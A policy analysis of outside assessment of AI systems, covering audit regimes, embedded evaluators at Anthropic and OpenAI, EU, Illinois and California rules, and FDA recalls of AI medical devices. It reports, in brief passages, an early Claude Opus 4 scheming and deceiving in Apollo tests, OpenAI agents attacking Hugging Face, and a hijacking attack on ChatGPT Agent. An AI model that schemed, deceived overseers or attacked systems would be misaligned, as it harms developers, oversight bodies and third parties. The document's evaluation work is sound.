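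The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city also relied mainly on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about an audit they don't know about.

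*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, treats the law as a warning because its scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. Few employers published an audit, and those that did could carry on as before, whatever the results were. The law's record is weak evidence of whether the auditors were competent or honest.

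### Developers and outsiders on the same system

Direct comparisons of what a developer and an outsider found in the same AI system are rare. One of the clearest involves Epic's sepsis model, which missed two thirds of sepsis cases when outside researchers tested it. Epic and the researchers both estimated the probability that the model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, while the researchers found 0.63. Different hospitals and different definitions of when sepsis begins may explain part of the gap, so it doesn't prove that Epic was dishonest, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model still needed the researchers' figure.

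Outsiders have found faults in language model systems that the developers missed or misjudged. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The government team then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that September that it had fixed the problem within one business day.

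In another case from 2025, the developer and the outside assessor largely agreed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often in tests. Anthropic's own testers had also found serious problems with early versions. Anthropic published Apollo's advice and released a later version that, according to Anthropic's own tests, schemed and deceived much less. Apollo's finding was useful, but buyers had to rely on Anthropic's claim that the problem was largely gone.

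In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. It also judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well behaved as its own models overall. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. Anthropic's models were also worse than o3 at resisting some attempts to get round their safeguards.

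A competitor is in some ways a good assessor, because it has the skill to test a model and no wish to flatter it. When two companies test each other's models, each also knows that the other will publish results about its models, which might encourage either fairness or politeness. The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't show that outsiders are more accurate, because each company used different tests. When Anthropic found a weakness in GPT-4o, it could have been because Anthropic used a better test, applied a harsher standard or was more candid. To distinguish between these explanations, both companies would have to run the same test on the same version of a model and publish their results without seeing each other's.

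These cases probably make outsiders look better than they are, because an assessor who finds a striking fault gets attention, while one who spends a month confirming the developer's results usually doesn't. The cases show that outsiders can sometimes find faults that a capable developer has missed, but not how often this happens or how much it costs per fault.

### The case for leaving it to developers

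Developers know their systems better than anyone else. They have the training data, the earlier versions and the records of what went wrong, and they can test a model every week while they are building it. An outside assessor who starts a month before release has to learn much of this first, often from the people whose work is under review.

Outside review also takes time. The Dutch vehicle authority took more than 18 months to review Tesla's driver assistance system, and a language model may be out of date after that long. If every update needed a full outside assessment, developers might delay both risky new features and fixes for known faults.

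Outside assessment also carries a security risk, because giving more people access to a model's parameters or a list of its most dangerous abilities creates more ways to steal them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, therefore supports outside assessment "where appropriate" as a complement to internal teams. It thinks outsiders can add expertise and independent methods, and it wants developers to decide when and how deeply to involve them.

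That last condition is the main weakness in the developers' position. Their knowledge is a good reason for them to assess their own systems first and in most detail, but it doesn't rule out outside checks. An outsider can work on the developer's premises, or check the developer's procedures and repeat a sample of its tests, which takes much less time than starting again. But a developer that decides what an outsider sees can withhold the parts that most need checking.

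Developers can also argue that liability already makes them careful, since a company that must pay for harm has an incentive to prevent it even without an assessor. Liability works best when victims can identify the cause, prove it, and find a company that can pay. PIP became insolvent, so injured women sued the certifier instead. People harmed by the hiring tool would probably be unable to identify the cause or prove it, and a catastrophe caused by an AI system could cost more than any developer could pay.

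### Repairing the weak premises

Most proposals for improving outside assessment try to prevent the developer's money from influencing the assessor's judgement. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, and proposes a common fund with independent managers and eligibility rules. This resembles the central pool in Gujarat, but if developers still chose their assessors, they could favour lenient ones.

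The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) asks Congress to create a clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors under direct government oversight, finance them through an industry fee and assign them to companies. Developers could opt in to the fee. But a company expecting a bad result has the most reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, unless customers, insurers or the law penalise it for doing so.

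Accreditation is popular partly because the field is disorganised. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), a report on turning AI assurance into a profession, describes existing work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. California has recently passed laws on standards for assessors and a public registry, as Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Shared standards should help exclude incompetent assessors. But Gujarat's auditors misreported even though they were accredited and had the right degrees, so accreditation does more to ensure skill than honesty.

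Random assignment deals with honesty more directly. Gujarat adopted it across the state in 2015, using software that matches auditors to plants so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. This would be harder for the most advanced AI models. There are only a few developers and perhaps a dozen organisations able to test for any given danger, so a random draw might send experts on cyberattacks to assess a biological risk. A clearinghouse could draw at random from those qualified for the task, but with three or four candidates, a developer could still expect to get the same assessor again soon.

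Rechecking an audit matters as much as who does it first. The federation's four main recommendations don't include a second team to retest a sample of audits, though a clearinghouse with oversight powers could easily arrange one. A clearinghouse could also test assessors with planted faults, an option that Gujarat didn't have. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it, and note that asking factories to pollute more for the same purpose may be impractical. Such a test is quite practical for software, because a clearinghouse could slip a positive control, a model with a known fault, into an assessor's work and publish how often each assessor found and reported the fault. This would test both skill and honesty, and buyers could compare assessors on something other than price.

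Different kinds of assessor may also need different liability rules. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, suggests that auditors might have to be held liable for poor work, while independent researchers might need legal protection when they test a system without the developer's permission. The PIP judgments show how auditor liability could work, since a certifier that may have to compensate patients has a reason to check the manufacturer's invoices.

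None of these designs requires anyone to act on a finding. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks and do more to protect AI companies than the people affected. For example, a developer might pay its fee, accept a randomly chosen auditor, receive an accurate report of a serious fault and release the model anyway, then cite the audit in court as evidence that it had taken care. To prevent this, a law or contract would have to specify in advance which results block a release and who can enforce the block.

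## Outside assessment of frontier AI models

Outside assessors now work inside Anthropic and are starting work inside OpenAI. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI developers. None of these arrangements lets the assessor block a release. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable level available), but it used export controls, not an AI safety law.

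### What developers publish before a release

The developer of a frontier model usually publishes a safety framework, evaluation results and a system card. The framework lists the company's capability thresholds and the actions it promises to take if a model reaches one. The system card, released with a particular model, combines that model's evaluation results with a description of the safeguards and the company's reasons for releasing the model.

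If one of a company's thresholds is whether a model can give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, the system card would describe the tests and state whether the company thinks the model has reached that threshold. Readers can check whether the conclusion follows from the published results, but not whether the company left out unfavorable results.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework, and a transparency report for each new model. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to a note by the law firm DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

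Some risks don't come from any single release, so Anthropic also publishes reports on risk across the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read a private version of the August 2026 report, along with other unpublished data. It reviewed the section on automated research, the use of AI to speed up the development of more capable AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had much less evidence for judging whether they had.

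### Testing a model, auditing promises and examining for the state

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model with 1,000 dangerous requests and to strengthen the model's safeguards if it answers too many. An outside tester tries the model directly, perhaps with requests the company never thought of. A compliance auditor checks whether the company ran the promised test on the right version and acted on the result, and may never use the model. A government examiner could do either job and may have legal powers that a private assessor lacks.

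The audit can pass a dangerous model if the promised test was poor, or fail a harmless one because, for example, the company ran a good test but published the result late.

| | Testing the model | Auditing compliance | US government examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Usually the developer | The developer, within legal rules on independence and skill in Illinois | The government |
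| Access | Whatever the two sides agree, from the finished model to internal versions and staff | All necessary materials, under the Illinois law | Models up to 30 days before release, if the company agrees |
| Who may redact the report | Usually the developer, within agreed limits | The developer, which must give reasons where it can | Unclear, because the government keeps the terms private |
| Can it stop a release? | No, though the tester can advise against it | No | Not under the voluntary framework, but the government has used other powers |

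OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4. For o3, a 2025 model, it gave testers early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and the final launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). The testers included METR, Apollo Research and American and British government institutes. In July 2026, Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*.

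Testing just before release now looks too late for some dangers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. An outside evaluator given the finished model for two weeks learns little about that internal use or how it was monitored. Apollo sells evaluations, so it gains from this argument, but the Hugging Face attack supports the argument.

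In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside these companies over a fixed month, rather than timing the assessment to a model's release.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way for Anthropic to be accountable for its decisions when some of the evidence is too sensitive to publish. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, desks and internal tools, and their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

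METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can demand redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture. Anthropic decides whether something falls into a category (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). But METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to a Ukrainian news report by Sizov (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

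Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had a broader right to redact this time, covering any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

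Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers move faster. That is understandable, and withholding them might even be good for safety if it slows a race. But METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so experts outside the two organisations might have read it differently, and they cannot see it. The narrower redaction categories announced in October might leave more evidence unredacted, though the one on model architecture could still cover a lot.

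### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four assessors, each with its own task, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
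| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), including failures that its monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models | Training runs, as seen from inside the model | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

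These are serious questions, and tests of a finished model can't answer the ones about training and internal use. But the access is narrower than Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent, and it decides on each request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

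Conversations with employees are also restricted. OpenAI has approved certain employees to speak to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

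Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". In the 737 MAX case, the most useful evidence was an old simulator result and an engineer's email, which an assessor limited to a fixed list of documents might never have seen. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

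Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work because its main readers are OpenAI's researchers. That work could still make the models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

Perhaps the most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, where Apollo thinks some of the most severe risks could arise. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes there. OpenAI announced in 2024 that this committee could delay a release, so a bad finding could have consequences even though Transluce can't stop anything itself.

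### The EU's duty to bring in outside testers

The EU comes closest to requiring outside tests before release. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how companies with the most capable models can meet the AI Act's duties on "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they meet their legal duties.

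A company that signs has to test its model for each systemic risk and also have qualified, independent evaluators do so. It can skip the outside evaluation if:

- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable model already on the market, or
- it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days.

The exception for similar models would cover a smaller, cheaper version of a company's best model if it scores no higher on the relevant tests and has no other known difference likely to raise the risk. This saves scarce evaluators from repeating the same checks. But the company makes the comparison itself and can use quick benchmarks, so it could miss a danger that those benchmarks don't measure.

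The exception for a company that searches for an evaluator but cannot find one could matter more, because few organisations can test for some dangers. The company must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release the model. It also has little reason to search hard, because an evaluator could find something unwelcome and, if the search fails, the company has to provide only a written justification.

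The company chooses the evaluators and explains its choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report also includes any available outside findings, subject to confidentiality. The company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model. Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines, evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission will normally order a restriction or withdrawal only after the model has been released.

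### Yearly audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The law, SB 315, requires audits of companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates, and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that these developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days to comply. The computing threshold could leave out a dangerous model if developers learn to reach the same ability with less computation.

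The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but its job is to check compliance. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains each deviation, recommends improvements and assesses the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper reads the audit as covering the part of the law on safety frameworks, while Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the law's obligations in general. The two firms also disagree on whether the duty to have a framework starts in 2027 or 2028.

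The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has 30 days from receiving the report to publish the redacted version and send it to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. DLA Piper found no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer must keep a full copy, so the attorney general could perhaps obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

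A developer can release a model without waiting for an audit. Suppose an auditor approves a company's procedures in January 2028, and in March the company releases a model without running one of the tests its framework promises. The next audit, in January 2029, might discover this, but by then people will have used the model for ten months. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release, but the company, not the auditor, writes it.

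The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest companies that the audit duty covers, those with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The fines will probably matter less to the largest developers than the embarrassment of a published deviation.

The law requires a company's framework to cover certain subjects, such as capability thresholds and the security of unreleased models, but the company decides where to set the thresholds. A company that commits to less would therefore find the audit easier to pass, and auditors can detect broken commitments more reliably than inadequate ones.

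### California's registry and the federal bills

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to use any. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies ways to verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation.

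Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes rules for assessors but no clear obligation for developers to hire one, although it refers to "new audit requirements". The laws could still help Illinois, where developers will soon have to find auditors in a young field.

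Congress has not required outside audits of frontier models. A Democrat and a Republican have released a discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act", which would have the government license and oversee verification organisations that large developers would hire. DLA Piper described it in July 2026 as a draft, which means its sponsors were still seeking comments. The bill from September 2025 that would ban non-compliant deployment has not become law either. Any bill still pending when a new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

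The White House has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The accord has four layers: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that makes sure problems are fixed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legal duty. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

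### Early access for the US government, or a licence?

On 2 June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House reviewed the resulting framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early August. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that it includes terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property, and a classified threshold. A smaller developer may therefore not know whether the framework covers its next model. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes discontent among smaller companies over the secrecy. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government was still withholding the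 details.

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, ten days after the order was issued, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreign countries and foreign nationals, and governments have mostly used them for goods such as weapons and advanced chips. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

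*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in the national security law publication Lawfare, describes the outcome as a licensing system in practice. A developer that has watched a competitor lose two products will find it hard to refuse "voluntary" access. However, no law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, and most AI companies have never had to deal with the framework.

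Whether this counts as licensing depends partly on the definition. The government has shown that it can keep a model off the market, which is the main effect of a licence. But in an ordinary licensing system, such as the one for aircraft, the applicant knows what it has to prove, the regulator has to decide by published rules, and approval gives the company some security. Frontier developers seem to face the restrictions of a licence without those protections. The public is also worse off, since outsiders can't tell whether a release went ahead because the model was safe or because officials didn't look closely.

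### Voluntary access, compulsory audits or a power to block

Supporters of voluntary access can point to how much METR has already seen. In 2026 its staff worked inside Anthropic with tools similar to those of the company's own risk teams, which no American law would have required. The evaluator and the developer can also change the terms within weeks as they learn what works, which is useful when the methods are so new.

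The main objection is that the developer can take the access away. Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't remove them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that it has close social ties to people in AI companies. METR discloses such ties and has shared a research centre with some of the companies' employees. Its November reports show that it can still publish an unwelcome judgement. But OpenAI narrowed its promise between September and November without breaking any rule, as one would expect from Gyges' argument about authority. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

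Compulsory audits solve part of this problem, because a company can't end them when it dislikes a finding, and they reach companies that would never have invited an auditor in. Critics reply that auditors don't yet have many standards to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove wrong, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards.

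This objection is strong against an auditor who certifies that a model is safe, but weaker against the kind of audit that Illinois will require. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, on the version it released, before release. Such an audit would tell the public less than many people will assume from the word "audit", but it could usefully reveal that a company skipped its own tests. Cotra's point about openness also applies to audits, since a heavily redacted report would leave other researchers with little to examine.

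A government power to block a release would give assessment findings a definite consequence, whereas under the voluntary schemes and the Illinois law nobody has to stop the release of a model with a serious fault. The case for such a power is strongest for harms that no later fine or recall could undo, such as a pandemic started with a model's help.

Deciding what should trigger the block is difficult. Tests that find no problems can't rule out rare failures, and experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so officials would often have to rely on their own judgement. They could delay a useful model for no good reason, or use safety as a pretext to punish a company they dislike. Without published criteria for the June withdrawal, nobody can say whether it prevented harm or only cost Anthropic 19 days of sales. A block on public release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging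 Face attack, which arose during development.

A narrower power would avoid some of these problems. A law could let officials block a release when the developer has refused an examiner access, skipped a test it promised in its framework, or failed to apply the safeguards that its own results require. Officials could establish these facts without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and the developer could challenge them in court. Companies might respond by promising less, so the law would also have to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

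## Pre-market evidence and recalls of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already block the release of a medical device. It must review most devices of moderate or high risk before anyone can sell them, and by December 2025 it had authorized 1,357 devices that use AI. Its records are public, so researchers can check whether devices with better evidence before release have fewer problems afterwards.

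### The FDA's routes to market

A device's route to market depends on its risk and whether a similar device is already on sale, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. The counts below are from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) and cover the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024.

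| Route | Type of device | What the manufacturer must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device legally on sale | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the similar one | 877 |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | The device is safe and effective in its own right | 22 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The same, under the most rigorous review | 2 |
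| Exempt | Mostly the lowest risk | Nothing before sale | 2 |

A manufacturer can also get the FDA to agree to later changes in advance. It submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Bellibatlu and colleagues trace these plans to the FDA's 2021 action plan for AI. For example, the maker of software that looks for cancer in lung scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act treats changes planned in advance in much the same way. If the tests in a plan are weak, they could let through a series of worse versions.

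### How a device gets through without a trial

Under 510(k), the manufacturer compares its device with one already on the market, called the predicate. According to an older FDA guide, manufacturers usually choose a recently cleared device as the predicate, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier one.

Suppose the first lung-scan program found 90% of cancers in a test on old scans. Reviewers then accept each later program if its detection rate is up to two percentage points below its predicate's, because a difference that small could be chance. The fifth program after the first could pass the same kind of comparison as the others and find only 80% of cancers. None of the manufacturers would have had to run a prospective study, which follows new patients from a set starting date, to find out whether the software helps patients.

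The FDA has known about this danger since at least 1986, when it warned in a memorandum, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, that devices with new or different risks would reach the market without adequate control if reviewers judged equivalence too broadly. The FDA can stop manufacturers from using an unsafe type of device as a predicate, and it has done so for 1,758 devices since 1976. But Windecker and colleagues point out that its rules don't stop a manufacturer from using a device that another company has voluntarily recalled.

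Only 53 of the 903 AI devices (6%) had a study that was clearly prospective, and 12 of those studies assigned patients at random. The true number may be higher, because about half of the manufacturers that reported a clinical study didn't describe its design. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked 34 devices to registered trials. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they probably missed some.

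The FDA defends 510(k) as a serious review, noting that the average application now runs to more than 1,000 pages and can include clinical data. It also points out that most of the device types the process covers have a long record of safe use. This is a good argument for a new version of a familiar thermometer but a weaker one for a machine-learning model, because two programs that do the same task with the same kind of scan can fail on different patients if they were trained on different data.

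### Two studies of recalls

In the United States, a recall can mean either correcting a device or removing it from use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, which gave 182 events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these.

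Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. The 43% is a share of recall events, and only about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year. The share is high partly because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its third year.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of validated devices had a recall, for example, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean about 10% of the others did. The researchers adjusted for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and whether the manufacturer was publicly traded. Being publicly traded had a stronger link with recalls, with an odds ratio of 5.9.

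It is less clear that prospective validation is better than retrospective validation, which tests a device on old records. Recalled devices averaged 2.0 recall events with prospective validation, 1.9 with retrospective validation and 3.4 with neither.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used Windecker and colleagues' list of 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. The raw figures look similar to those in the earlier study.

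| Clinical study before release | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The link became much weaker when Ren and colleagues included more than 30 other factors in a statistical model of the time to recall. Devices with missing information had a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning that they were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices that had a study. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, ran from 0.84 to 3.52 and so included 1, which would mean no difference. The model estimated a 4.9% chance of recall in the first year for a typical device whose maker stated that it had done no study, and 3.7% for the same device with a study. The intervals around those two estimates overlap almost completely.

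Ren and colleagues still report missing information as a risk factor, because they require only an 80% probability that the hazard ratio is above 1. A factor can meet that threshold even if there is a nearly 20% chance that it is associated with fewer recalls.

#### Why the results differ in strength

The most important difference is probably whether a device includes hardware, such as a scanner, which can also overheat or break. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the AI devices with hardware and 2.1% of the software-only ones. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference, and at least 27 of their 182 events involved physical or biochemical hazards. A better test of the AI would probably not have prevented these events.

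Differences in hardware alone could explain most of the raw gap in recall rates. Suppose that half of the devices without a study included hardware, but only a tenth of those with one did. If studies made no difference, we would expect recall rates of about 7.1% for devices without a study and 3.1% for those with one, close to the 7.8% and 2.6% that Ren and colleagues found. The hardware shares are invented to show how easily a third factor could explain the link.

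Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. Their model includes problems reported after sale, taken from an FDA database and from safety notices in 18 European countries. If a manufacturer skips a clinical study and its device then confuses users, whose complaints lead to a recall, those complaints are part of how the missing study caused the recall. Adjusting for them hides some of the effect of skipping the study. A European safety notice may even concern the same fault as the American recall, so the model would partly be adjusting for the outcome it is trying to predict.

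The later study also didn't adjust for whether the manufacturer was publicly traded, which was the strongest factor in the earlier one. The two studies cover mostly the same devices, so they are not independent. Together they make it plausible that devices without clinical evidence have more recalls, but they can't show that requiring a clinical study would have prevented any recalls.

### Recalls and harm

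A manufacturer may recall a device because of a misleading label that has hurt nobody. The FDA classifies recalls by how dangerous the fault is, but both studies counted a device as recalled regardless of the class. Companies also start most recalls themselves, so a company that looks hard for faults may have a worse recall record than one that doesn't.

Sales also affect whether a device is recalled. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 99% of the recalled units. People are more likely to notice a fault in a program that 2,000 hospitals use than in one that only two use.

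An AI device can do harm without being recalled. If the lung-scan software misses a small tumour and the radiologist trusts it, the patient may not be diagnosed until a year later, and perhaps nobody will connect the delay with the software. Manufacturers can also fix a model through an ordinary update that they don't label a recall, and Lee and colleagues couldn't count those fixes.

Some recalls also concern problems that an accuracy test would not find. In Ren and colleagues' data, the most common problem was how people used the devices, which affected 12 of the 43 recalled devices. A test on stored scans has no users, so it can't show whether a busy nurse will misread the screen.

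### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of American hospitals without the FDA's pre-market review. In a study published in 2021, outside researchers tested the model on records from the University of Michigan's hospitals and found a ranking score of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Epic had plenty of data for its sepsis model, from 405,000 patient encounters according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but the way it measured sepsis was a problem. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised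 it. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, when a warning is of little use. When the model raised an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of developing sepsis during the stay.

One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. An outside assessor who checked only Epic's arithmetic would probably have confirmed its figures.

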